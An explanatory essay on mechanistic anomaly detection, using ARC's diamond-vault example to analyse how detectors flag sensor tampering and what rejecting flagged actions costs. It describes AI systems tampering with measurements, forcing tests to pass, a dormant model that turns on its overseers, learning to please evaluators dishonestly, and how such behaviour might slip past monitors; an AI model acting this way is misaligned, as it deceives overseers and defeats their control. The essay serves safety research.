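# Is it enough to reject flagged AI actions when the remaining options are uncompetitive?

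## What does an anomaly detector flag, and what does it mean to reject an action?

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an AI safety technique proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. It aims to flag cases in which a model reaches a good-looking result through an unusual internal process, so that the people overseeing the model can decline to act on that result. Part of its appeal is that overseers might avoid a dangerous action without ever working out what the action does. But many powerful or profitable actions may also work in unusual ways, and an overseer who rejects them all may have only weak options left, or none.

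### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the underlying problem with a toy scenario. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault against robbers. It can operate machinery such as robot arms and trap doors in long, complicated sequences. The owner cannot follow most of these sequences, but can look at camera footage and judge whether the diamond still seems to be there.

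The predictor is a model that forecasts what the cameras will show if the system takes a given action, which can be a whole sequence of movements. A search procedure then looks for an action after which the diamond appears safe. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2022) describes the simplest version of this search, which loops over every possible action and predicts the consequences of each. If P(a) is the footage that the predictor forecasts for action a, and V is a score for how safe the diamond looks in that footage, the search returns the action with the highest V(P(a)).

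That formula contains no term for the diamond. Suppose one action drops the robber through a trap door, while another lets the robber leave with the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera showing the diamond in its usual place. Even if the predictor forecasts both outcomes perfectly, the footage looks equally good, so both actions get the same score. That gives the search no basis for choosing the trap door over the screen.

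Putting up the screen is sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without making the world good. Even if tampering and honest protection get the same score, the AI may be more likely to choose tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* points out that the danger arises when corrupting the sensors is easier than achieving the real goal. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the available actions would stop the robber and a thousand would fool the cameras, all with the top score. A search that tries actions in random order and stops at the first top-scoring one will choose tampering about 99 times in 100. This can happen even if the AI doesn't want the diamond gone, since the predictor is forecasting correctly and the search is maximising the score that its owner wrote.

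More cameras would make tampering harder, but the search would still select actions that produce good footage. ARC worries that developers who keep strengthening their measurements this way could build systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a "Diamond" object. A protector's code and a robber's code act on the list, then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock that is just as hard, but the protector's code has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three checks still pass. The paper also gives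 a more everyday example, in which a coding model that is rewarded when a program passes a set of tests may force the tests to pass instead of writing a program that works.

The diamond stands for people being safe. The 2021 report opens with a version in which the cameras show happy humans regardless of what is happening to them.

Christiano and colleagues argued that to forecast the picture on the screen correctly, a predictor must in some sense take the screen into account, so it "knows" a fact that the footage leaves out. They called the task of getting a model to report such facts eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The obvious approach is to train a model to answer questions about the vault, but Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model.

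### An unusual reason for an ordinary result

Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how the predictor arrived at its forecast, rather than asking it for an answer. In this literature, a mechanism is the internal route by which a model reaches an output. For the trap door, the mechanism is roughly "the diamond is there, so the camera shows it". For the screen, it is "the screen displays a diamond, so the camera shows one". The computations should differ even though they predict the same footage.

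*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates the same point with an image classifier. The classifier can label a picture "airplane" because it has the features of an airplane, or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained the classifier to respond to. Someone who sees only the label can't tell which happened.

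To decide which route counts as normal, the overseer needs a trusted set of cases in which it is confident that no tampering or other bad behaviour occurred. The normal reason is the mechanism that explains why the results look good across that set. When a new case also looks good, the detector checks whether the normal reason explains that result, and flags the case if it does not.

A trusted set usually consists of easy cases, because people can vouch for those. Roger and colleagues wrote 29 templates for simple actions in the vault, none of which can produce tampering, and built their trusted programs from those alone. Another 76 templates supplied the harder actions, some of which do tamper. They suggest that in real training, an overseer might draw trusted cases from an early stage in which the AI imitates human demonstrations and people still understand what it is doing. In *Mechanistic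 Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer questions correctly when certain names appeared in the prompt, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when other names did. Their trusted set held only examples of the correct mode from the easiest quarter of the questions. They tested their detectors on the hardest quarter, with both modes mixed together.

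Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a heist that shows how demanding the idea of a normal reason can be. A robber swaps a diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the image never changes. Normally, a diamond looks steady on camera because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but in the heist the image stays steady because the robber studied the diamond and made an object that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-by-atom replica would not restore the normal reason, because the usual explanation is that nothing large disturbed the atoms, whereas the robber took the original diamond away.

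An unusual mechanism is different from an unusual input or output. Suppose the owner paints the vault bright green. The predictor now receives an input unlike anything in the trusted set, but it may still forecast a diamond on camera because a diamond is there, which is the normal reason. Or suppose a small earthquake will roll the diamond into a corner. The forecast footage is strange, but the cameras still show the diamond where it lies. In the heist, the vault at the start and the footage at the end both look normal, and only the mechanism connecting them has changed. A monitor that looked for odd inputs would flag the paint, and one that looked for odd footage would flag the earthquake, but both would miss the theft. Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the anomaly is in the mechanism the system uses, and that what the system does may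 look quite ordinary.

A real detector can still struggle with a test that is out of distribution, meaning unlike the cases in the trusted set. Green paint might alter the predictor's internal workings enough to set off a false alarm. The distinction describes what a detector ought to respond to, but no one has yet made it exact. Erik, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, notes that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has itself made the idea a lower priority. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's personal view of the agenda, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

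Experimenters have built detectors anyway, using measurable stand-ins for "mechanism". Johnston and colleagues, for example, measured how far a model's internal activity on a new question was from its activity on the trusted set. So anyone arguing about whether to reject flagged actions has to specify whether they mean the ideal detector, which responds only to abnormal reasons, or one of the existing approximations.

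### From a flag to a decision

A flag by itself changes nothing. Johnston and colleagues mention two uses for it: an overseer can discard the flagged case, or investigate it more deeply. Investigation requires somebody who can make sense of the case, and the owner of the vault usually cannot. Discarding asks much less of the overseer, and it gives a simple decision procedure:

1. Propose a range of possible actions.
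2. Predict what the sensors will show after each one.
3. Flag the actions whose results look good for an abnormal reason.
4. Choose the best of the rest.

The search still maximises V(P(a)), but only over actions that the detector has let through. ARC's version is deliberately cautious about the third step. When the planner protects the diamond, it selects only plans for which the diamond appears safe and an abnormal reason for this is not even plausible.

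Here is how the procedure might run on a night when the owner expects a robber who cannot break through a bolted door:

| Possible action | Predicted footage | Reason for the footage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a screen in front of the camera | Diamond in place | The screen shows a picture of it | Flagged |
| Swap in a fake diamond | Diamond in place | The fake reflects light the same way | Flagged |
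| Bolt the door | Diamond in place | The diamond is there | Passes |
| Do nothing | Empty stand | The diamond has gone | Passes, with a low score |

The owner rejects the screen and the fake, and bolts the door instead. Rejecting an action means not taking it because the detector flagged it, and then choosing among the others. Bolting the door is the unflagged alternative, an available action that the detector doesn't flag. The owner loses nothing by rejecting the flagged actions here, because bolting the door protects the diamond as well as any action could.

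Suppose instead that the robber is good with locks. Bolting the door then also leads to an empty stand, so no action that passes the detector will save the diamond. Some elaborate use of the robot arms might save it, but the detector may flag that action along with the screen and the fake if it keeps the diamond safe in a way that no trusted case did. The owner can either take an action that passes but won't save the diamond, or refuse the task, which means taking no action on it. Refusal differs from rejection in that it applies to the whole task rather than to particular actions, but enough rejections leave an overseer in much the same position.

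The detector has made no mistake about the screen or the fake. The owner has still lost the diamond, though without being deceived, since the cameras accurately show an empty stand.

Most real cases would fall between these two nights. Something useful passes, but it is slower, weaker or less profitable than what the detector flagged. Whether that is good enough depends on what others can do. An overseer's choices are competitive if they achieve nearly as much as a similar actor would achieve without rejecting flagged actions. Christiano applied a similar standard in a reply to a commenter, where he distinguished footage that hides a theft from a predictor that simply makes mistakes. The mistakes worried him less, because developers can retrain on the new data, and doing so puts them at no competitive disadvantage against someone who just wants power. Rejecting flagged actions does not automatically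 meet that standard, since the other actor can still take them.

The procedure can therefore fail by letting a harmful action through, or by rejecting every harmful action but leaving the user with nothing of much use. A detector that catches every harmful action could still often fail in the second way, and if the diamond stands for people's safety, that failure can also lead to deaths. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged a similar trade-off in discussing debate and amplification, two other methods for supervising AI systems that are hard to understand. It observed that when those methods fail, the result may be uncompetitive systems rather than sensor tampering. It considered this the better outcome, but warned that a large enough competitive gap could itself be catastrophic unless developers coordinate.

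## Why would an overseer not need to understand what was flagged?

A factory can reject a faulty widget without knowing what is wrong with it, as long as its average widget is good. In Mark Xu's example on AXRP, the factory measures every widget and doesn't sell any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same policy to a model's reasoning. If it works, the owner of the vault can reject the screen and the fake diamond without learning what is wrong with either.

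### The premises

The case for rejecting an action without understanding it rests on three premises about safety:

1. Tampering makes results look good through a different mechanism from honest success.
2. A detector can pick up that difference from trusted cases alone, with no examples of tampering.
3. An action that nobody takes does no harm.

If these conditions hold, the overseer can avoid tampering without understanding how the tampering works. The detector only has to compare a new case with honest ones, and the overseer can reject an action without knowing what it would have done.

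That conclusion is only about avoiding harm. Anyone who recommends rejection as a way to run a useful AI system also needs two premises about usefulness, which usually go unstated:

4. Enough honest actions succeed for the normal reason, so the detector lets them pass.
5. The best action that passes is competitive with the best action of any kind.

The premise that an untaken action does no harm holds only for harm the action itself would have caused, and only if the flag comes in time. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described the hope as catching an AI while it is planning to kill people, before it carries out the plan. Rejecting an action can still allow harm that the action would have prevented, such as a theft that the robot arms could have stopped.

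Christiano recognised a version of this problem in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post. He was discussing treacherous turns, in which a model that behaved well during training begins to act against its overseers. A flag would give the overseers a chance to shut the model down and retrain it on that case. But he warned that in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. In others, the overseers might be unable to adequately supervise the flagged case, so they could not tell the model what it should have done. They could still decline the action, but not use the case to improve the model.

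### Detecting a difference without naming it

A simplified predictor shows how a detector could recognise tampering without a description of it. Suppose the predictor first infers one of three states: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone and a screen hides the loss, or the diamond is gone and nothing hides the loss. It then forecasts the footage. The first two states produce the same picture of a diamond.

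Researchers who look inside this predictor see a large neural network with unlabeled parts. They study it on trusted cases, which they wrote themselves and which contain no screens. They find a unit that switches on when the diamond is safe and notice that the forecast shows a diamond exactly when this unit is on. They leave the network's other parts unexplained because none of them affects the forecast in these cases. Their explanation therefore covers only a subgraph, meaning some of the network's units and the connections between them.

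In a new case, the forecast shows a diamond while that unit is off. According to the researchers' account, the forecast should show an empty stand, so something outside the subgraph must have produced the diamond. The researchers can conclude this without finding the part responsible or guessing that it represents a screen.

They don't need to know what the familiar unit represents either. If they replace the label "diamond is safe" with "unit 7", the rule becomes that the forecast shows a diamond exactly when unit 7 is on, and the new case breaks it just as clearly. The detector needs the subgraph and a way to check whether each unit's value follows from the values of the units that feed into it, but it doesn't need the labels.

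This makes the task different from interpretability, which tries to describe a model's internal workings in terms people understand. A computer could search for a subgraph that reproduces the trusted behaviour without explaining it to anyone. The search may still be very hard, since someone has to decide which subgraphs to consider and find a good one among an enormous number.

Xu applied similar reasoning to a model whose bad behaviour lies dormant. Each day, the model checks whether it has reached day 50. Until then it behaves well, and on day 50 it kills everyone. If training stops at day 40, any good explanation of the model's perfect record has to include the fact that the check always came back negative. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies and the detector flags the case, even if the overseer doesn't know what the model was going to do next.

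Xu acknowledged that this rule could flag too much. A harmless model that had only seen dates before 2023 might set off the detector when given a date in 2024.

Two commenters under the Alignment Research Center's post doubted that bad behaviour would always show up as a new mechanism. Vikrant Varma suggested that a model might reason deceptively throughout the trusted set, so deception would be part of the normal reason for its behaviour. Christiano replied that if such a model repeatedly considers whether to betray its overseers and always decides to tell the truth, replacing its decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" still explains everything it did. That simpler explanation fails when the model later lies, so the detector flags the lie.

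Ramana Kumar worried that an explanation might keep working on cases where it should fail. It might describe circuits that merely behave like object permanence (the principle that things stay put when nobody disturbs them) on the trusted set, and still "explain" the forecast after a thief had taken the diamond. Christiano answered that this would do no damage as long as some other explanation fitted the trusted cases and failed on the new one, because his method acts on whichever explanation fails. He thought it plausible that a real counterexample was impossible, but conceded that nobody could settle the question without a satisfactory definition of an explanation.

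Filan's objection is harder to answer. A person learning chess has to think about tempo and position for the first time, but at a high level they may be reasoning as they do in other games. At that level, a model that is always waiting for a chance to take over is also doing the same thing on day 50 as on day 1. If the detector describes mechanisms broadly enough to count chess as normal, it may also count the takeover as normal. A narrower description would catch the takeover but might also flag chess. Xu called this an extremely valid objection. Whether tampering counts as a different mechanism depends partly on how finely the detector divides mechanisms.

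### Rejecting whatever might be bad

An appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post describes Christiano's method for choosing among explanations. In the method's simplest form, the diamond can look safe for any of N separate reasons, which occur on the trusted set with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Some of these reasons may be bad. The overseer doesn't know which ones, only that together they account for at most a small share ε of the total probability. Tampering can be on the list even if it never happened in the trusted set, because the model may still give it some probability there.

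The method has three steps:

1. Find every set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the total. Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good", because whatever it leaves out is small enough to consist entirely of bad reasons.
2. When the diamond looks safe in a new case, work out what fraction of that result each plausibly good set explains.
3. Take the smallest of these fractions, and flag the case if it is too low.

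Let r_k be the fraction of the new result that reason k is responsible for. The score is the minimum, over all plausibly good sets S, of the sum of r_k for the reasons k in S.

If ε is an upper limit on the bad share, the true set of good reasons is one of the plausibly good sets. The score is the minimum over these sets, so it cannot exceed the fraction that the good reasons explain. A score near 1 therefore means that good reasons explain nearly all of the result, even though nobody has identified which reasons are good.

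Here are some invented figures for the vault, with shares that add up to 1:

| Reason the diamond looks safe | Share on the trusted set | Result at ε = 0.001 | Result at ε = 0.00045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody attempts a theft | 0.9000 | Passes | Passes |
| A guard stops the robber | 0.0991 | Passes | Passes |
| A trap door stops the robber | 0.0005 | Flagged | Passes |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.0004 | Flagged | Flagged |
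| A new honest method stops the robber | 0 | Flagged | Flagged |

When ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set must account for at least 0.999 of the total. A set without the guard accounts for only 0.9009, so every plausibly good set includes the guard. If the guard stops a robber tonight, all of these sets fully explain the result, so the score is 1 and the case passes.

A set can omit tampering, however, because the remaining reasons add up to 0.9996. It can also omit the trap door, for a total of 0.9995, or both, for a total of 0.9991. On a night when the diamond looks safe only because of tampering, at least one plausibly good set explains none of the result, so the score is 0 and the detector flags the case. The detector also flags a night when the trap door saves the diamond, although the trap door is harmless.

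Lowering ε to 0.00045 raises the requirement to 0.99955. A set without tampering still qualifies at 0.9996, but a set without the trap door falls just short at 0.9995. Every plausibly good set now includes the trap door, so the trap door passes while tampering does not.

The overseer can't lower ε indefinitely. At 0.0003, no set can leave out any of the four reasons that occur on the trusted set, so tampering passes too. This is a false negative, a harmful action that the detector fails to flag. It happens because the overseer assumed that the bad reasons account for at most 0.0003, when they account for 0.0004. With these figures, only values of ε from 0.0004 up to just below 0.0005 catch tampering and pass the trap door. An overseer who doesn't know which reason is which cannot aim for that range. If the two shares were swapped, no value of ε would do both.

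When one reason is responsible for the whole result, the test only checks whether that reason's share is larger than ε. The calculation uses no information about trap doors or cameras, so an overseer can use the test without understanding the reasons, but the test can also treat a trap door like tampering.

The detector flags any honest method that has never occurred on the trusted set, however small ε is, because a set can leave that method out without excluding any trusted cases. It therefore flags good new methods as well as new forms of tampering.

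Some results will have more than one cause. If the guard is responsible for 70% of the result and tampering for 30%, the score is 0.7 at either value of ε, and the overseer has to decide whether that is enough. Christiano noted that real reasons won't divide this neatly. His method still requires that they behave roughly like terms in a sum, each included or left out as a whole. If a set could leave out individual nights, it could always leave out one like tonight, and the detector would flag everything.

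Even on ordinary nights, the test will flag some harmless actions, which are false positives. In the example, with ε set to 0.001, this happens whenever the trap door catches a robber, which is on 5 in every 10,000 nights when the diamond looks safe. On AXRP, Xu argued that overseers can lower this rate by collecting more trusted cases. If they have a million and flag any mechanism that never appeared in them, a mechanism much more common than one in a million would probably have appeared already, so he put the false positive rate at around one in a million. This only works if new cases come from the same distribution as the trusted ones.

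Many rare mechanisms can together cause a common problem. A thousand harmless mechanisms that each occur once in a million cases would together account for one case in a thousand, and a trusted set of a million cases would probably miss many of them. In Christiano's more extreme example, a billion equally important types of object permanence make the diamond look safe, and ε is one in a billion. A plausibly good set can leave out any one type, so the test cannot distinguish that type from tampering. If each ordinary night depended on a single type, the detector would flag every night.

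Christiano considered this sort of false positive mild and manageable. The overseer could use a smaller ε, or the AI could propose a range of plans in which the reasons for success occur in roughly their normal proportions. Leaving out one type of object permanence would then remove only a billionth of the result, so the range as a whole would pass. This helps when the reasons are varied but familiar, but an AI whose only good plan works for an unfamiliar reason cannot offer such a range.

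### What the overseer still has to know

Even if the overseer doesn't need to understand the flagged case, someone has to understand the trusted ones. If tampering made up 1% of the trusted set while the overseer believed it was at most 0.1%, the detector would treat tampering as normal and let it pass. Xu said he wanted to assume the trusted set was clean, but acknowledged that one could argue about whether that was reasonable.

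The overseer also has to trust the detector. Charlie Steiner, another commenter under the Alignment Research Center's post, asked whether a second AI would have to judge whether the first was reasoning normally, and a third judge the second. Christiano replied that his proposal involved no second AI. The detector has to find an explanation of the trusted cases, then find a part of it that still covers almost all of them but not the new case. He described both as problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find.

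In the vault example, an overseer can check the flag without knowing what any of the reasons are. To justify flagging the tampering at ε = 0.001, the detector can produce a set containing the other three reasons. The overseer can add up their shares, get 0.9996, and see that the set is plausibly good and doesn't cover the new case.

A decision to let an action pass is harder to check than a flag. It is justified only if no plausibly good set fails to explain the result, and a weak search may miss such a set. With four separate reasons, a person could check all 16 possible sets by hand. An explanation of a large neural network could have vastly more parts, and those parts may interact. The easy check therefore protects the overseer against unjustified flags, but unjustified passes are more dangerous.

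All of this assumes that the detector has a list of reasons and their shares, which nobody can yet produce for a large neural network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had just come back to lead ARC, wrote that its plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he gives a less than 50-50 chance. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

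If researchers achieved those goals, they would have explanations but would still need to turn them into a detector. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an Alignment Research Center researcher admits being unable even to begin describing how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and doubts that anyone else there can explain it in detail. Many colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible. For now, the claim that a detector can work from trusted cases alone is the weakest of the three safety premises.

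### Why not ask the model instead?

Understanding the flagged actions would be better. If an honest model told the owner that one plan hides the camera behind a screen and another drops the robber through a trap door, the owner could reject the first and keep the second. Rejecting flagged actions without understanding them gives up the ability to tell good plans from bad ones, and it is appealing mainly because developers may be unable to guarantee that the model's reports are true.

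The impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues published in June 2026 sets out one version of the problem. In their setting, developers train a model to answer questions about facts that they cannot observe directly, and an evaluator rewards the answers. An honest model gives the answer it believes is most likely to be true. An "evaluation simulator" gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. The theorem makes four assumptions:

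- The training reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in at least one situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between all models that behave optimally in the training situations. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

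Under these assumptions, an indifferent training method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model. The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the evaluator is right, so a model whose only goal is to match the evaluator performs perfectly in training. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this model also gives the wrong answer.

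Friedl and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with a model that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and gets every one right, so the developers can't tell from the labels whether the model learned to judge code or to predict the engineer. The developers then give the model some code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A model that learned to judge code would report the flaw, while a model that learned to predict the engineer would call the code correct.

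The problem is worse if the model can learn to predict mistakes that the evaluator makes during training. Friedl and colleagues proved that, under further technical conditions, every model that behaves optimally is then dishonest, because repeating the evaluator's mistakes earns more reward than correcting them.

When the evaluator is perfect during training, though, the theorem shows only that a dishonest model is possible, not how likely one is. It also doesn't rule out methods that favour honest models on some other basis, such as the interpretability-based feedback that Friedl and colleagues suggest. Their framework assumes that the developers and the model use the same variables to describe the world. A real model might have no concept that closely matches "the diamond is safe", and it would then be unclear what counted as an honest answer.

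Mechanistic anomaly detection faces a similar ambiguity, because several accounts of the good reasons may fit the trusted cases. Ordinary training produces one of the models that fit, and the developers cannot be sure which. Christiano's method considers every plausibly good set of reasons and judges the action by the least favourable one. It can be this cautious because it only has to decide whether an action may go ahead. If it cannot distinguish the trap door from tampering, it can reject both, whereas a model that reports whether the diamond is safe has to give an answer.

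Advice from other AI systems may not help an overseer understand a flagged action. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to break down at some point. Humans relying on advice they cannot trust would eventually fail to recognise malicious behaviour even when someone pointed it out to them. They might be unable to tell whether an AI assistant had found a real threat or was raising a false alarm. An overseer who did not know whether to believe the explanation for a flag could still reject the action.

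### When are the leftover cases rare enough to avoid?

Someone made a similar suggestion in the discussion under the 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues, about a penalty for actions that resemble tampering. They proposed that developers combine the penalty with all the other available fixes, so that it would only have to handle cases that people could not understand even with AI assistance. These cases might be rare enough that developers could avoid them.

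The suggestion was tentative, and the same participant worried that the penalty might apply far too widely. It would apply to situations in the model's picture of the world that were close to ones no human could understand, and perhaps every situation was close to one of those.

The two premises about usefulness would be much easier to defend if tasks rarely lacked a good unflagged alternative. If only one task in a thousand lacked one, an overseer could skip that task and still get almost everything else done. But a reason can be rare overall and still be the only one available when it matters. At ε = 0.001, the owner of the vault rejects the trap door and loses very little on an average night, since most nights nobody attempts a theft and the guard stops nearly every robber who comes. But if the trap door catches the robbers who get past the guard, it is the owner's only honest defence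 on those nights, and the detector flags it every time.

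## What does rejecting flagged actions cost?

The loss from rejecting the trap door varies a lot from night to night. The vault's owner can use a simple decision model to weigh that loss against the harm avoided.

### A single choice

Suppose the detector flags an action and the overseer cannot tell whether it is harmful. Let q be the probability that it is. A harmful action leaves the overseer worse off by L than the best unflagged alternative would have, and a harmless one leaves the overseer better off by G. An overseer who wants the best result on average should reject the action when

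qL > (1 − q)G.

If q is 0.01 and G is 1, rejection is right when L is above 99, because the overseer rejects 99 harmless actions for each harmful one and loses G on each of those false positives.

The value of q depends on both the detector's accuracy and how common harmful actions are. Suppose one of 10,000 possible actions is harmful, and the detector flags it along with 1% of the harmless ones. Only one of about 101 flagged actions is then harmful, so q is about 0.01. In the earlier example, a thousand actions would fool the cameras and ten would stop the robber. If the detector flagged all 1,010, q would be about 0.99, and rejection would be right whenever L was more than a hundredth of G.

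The formula also assumes that the alternative is safe. If the alternative had a 0.5% chance of causing the same harm, rejecting the flagged action would remove only half the risk, and L would have to exceed 198.

### Many correct rejections can make a weak policy

Suppose the overseer faces 100 choices. In each one, the best action is worth 1 if it is harmless and the next best is worth 0.7, so G is 0.3. The detector flags the best action in 60 of the choices and always passes the next best. If the overseer rejects every flagged action, they get 1 from each of 40 choices and 0.7 from each of the other 60. The total is 82, so the policy keeps 82% of the value.

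If q is 0.01 and L is 100, taking a flagged action gains 0.297 and loses 1 on average, so each of the 60 rejections is right. Taking all 60 flagged actions would cut the expected total from 82 to about 40.

Even so, if the risks are independent, there is about a 55% chance that none of the 60 actions is harmful. An actor who took them all would then finish with 100. So an overseer who correctly rejected all 60 would, more often than not, end up behind an actor who wrongly took them. If the harm falls on other people, the less careful actor may come out ahead even when something goes wrong.

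A gap like this can compound. Suppose an actor who always takes the best action, and is lucky enough to avoid harm, grows by 20% a year. After ten years, that actor is 6.2 times its original size. If growth is proportional to the value of the actions taken, an actor who keeps 82% of the value grows by 16.4% a year and ends up 4.6 times its original size. If the detector flags the best action in every choice, the actor keeps only 70% of the value, grows by 14% a year and ends up 3.7 times its original size. This last actor falls behind the first by 5% each year and is 40% smaller after ten years.

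An overseer who judges each action separately will miss the harm of falling behind unless G includes it. With q at 0.01 and L at 100, taking the flagged action becomes right once G exceeds 1.01, more than three times the direct loss of 0.3. Whether falling behind does that much harm depends on what rivals would do with their lead.

### What is left to choose from

How much value a rejection loses depends mostly on which other actions pass the detector. There may be a good unflagged alternative, only weak ones, or nothing useful, in which case the overseer has to refuse the task. The table gives an example of each, again with a best action worth 1 and q at 0.01. The last column assumes the detector flags the best action in 60% of choices.

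| What passes the detector | Value of the best unflagged option | G | Reject if L is above | Value the policy keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good alternative | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 98.8% |
| Only weak alternatives | 0.70 | 0.30 | 29.7 | 82% |
| Nothing useful, so the overseer refuses | 0 | 1 | 99 | 40% |

When a good alternative is available, rejecting a flagged action loses little, so it is worthwhile even if the possible harm is modest. When only weak alternatives pass, each rejection gives up more, so the overseer needs a stronger reason to reject, and the losses add up over many choices.

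The table assumes that refusing, which means doing nothing, is worth exactly 0. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on making decisions from uncertain forecasts, describes avoiding all action as the extreme that ensures safety but has no practical use. That description fits a trader who stays out of the market, but not a doctor with a sick patient or the owner of a vault with a robber inside. When refusing causes harm, G is larger than the whole value of the flagged action.

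Two policies can keep the same share of the value and still differ in how useful they are. An overseer who loses 30% of the value in 60% of choices keeps 82% overall, as does one who has to refuse in 18% of choices and loses nothing in the rest. In a project that needs all ten of its steps, the first overseer can use the weaker alternatives and still finish, though not as well. The second has only about a 14% chance of finishing without a refusal, if each step carries the same independent risk.

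### Which harmless actions the detector flags

The overall false positive rate is a poor measure of these losses because it weights every harmless action equally. Suppose the AI chooses among 100 harmless actions each time, and the second-best is again worth 70% as much as the best.

One detector flags ten of the 100 actions at random. It flags the best action in 10% of choices, so the overseer keeps about 97% of the value, or slightly less because the detector sometimes flags the next best action too. Another detector flags only the best action in 60% of choices and nothing in the rest. Its false positive rate is 0.6%, compared with 10% for the random detector, but the overseer keeps only 82% of the value, losing about six times as much as with the random detector.

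The performance lost by rejecting flagged actions depends on how often the detector flags harmless actions among those the overseer would otherwise choose. A very low overall false positive rate does little to limit this. If only one action in a million is among the best, a detector with a false positive rate of one in a million could flag all of the best actions. So even if a million trusted cases are enough to reach that rate, as Xu hopes, performance could still fall heavily.

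### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input. If the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the system should decline when its probability of being wrong is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system with c at 0.2, which should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The decision is the same whether the system is 88% or 96% sure.

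The decision model for flagged actions is the same rule on a different scale. Compared with taking a harmless action, rejection falls short by G and taking a harmful action falls short by G + L. Dividing both by G + L makes the cost of an error 1 and the cost of rejection

c = G / (G + L).

If G is 1 and L is 99, c is 0.01, so the overseer should reject any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. An overseer who can't estimate q precisely can still apply the rule if it is clear whether q is above or below c.

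No rule that declines the same share of cases as Chow's rule makes fewer errors. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, also proved that the share of cases a system declines under Chow's rule cannot exceed its original error rate divided by c, because every declined case has at least a probability c of error.

When the stakes are moderate, this limit keeps an overseer from rejecting too many actions. Suppose 0.1% of the actions the overseer would otherwise take are harmful. If c is 0.01, the overseer rejects at most 10% of actions. But if L rises from 99 to 999, c falls to 0.001 and the limit rises to 100%, which allows the overseer to reject every action. The limit therefore no longer prevents excessive rejection when the possible harm is large enough to make rejection most attractive.

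The limit also gives every case the same weight. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of the rule in which c varies from case to case, and an overseer needs that version because G varies so much. Take a flagged action with q at 0.01 and L at 100. If G is 0.3, c is about 0.003 and the overseer should reject the action. If G is 10, c is about 0.09 and the overseer should take it. An overseer who used a single threshold for all actions would get one of these choices wrong.

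Some overseers will be unable to put G and L on the same scale, for instance when G is money and L is lives. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) studies two methods that don't require a common scale. A designer can set a maximum average error for the answers the system gives and have it answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum share of cases it must answer and make the average error on those as small as possible. The paper proves that both methods lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, in which the system answers when the expected error is below some threshold, declines when it is above, and, if necessary, chooses at random when it is exactly equal.

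An overseer can set a maximum error or a minimum share of cases the system must answer, but the trade-off remains because meeting one target doesn't guarantee an acceptable level of the other. For example, an overseer who promises that at most one action in 10,000 will be harmful may find that hardly any valuable actions qualify.

The larger difficulty for anomaly detection is that Chow's guarantee requires exact probabilities. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell, England, which classifiers had to sort into five kinds of land, such as potatoes and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at the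 rejection rates they compared, which went up to 20%. But they set the thresholds using the test images themselves, which favours a method with more thresholds to adjust. An overseer also could not easily use this approach, because tuning the thresholds requires examples of the system's mistakes, and a clean trusted set contains no tampering.

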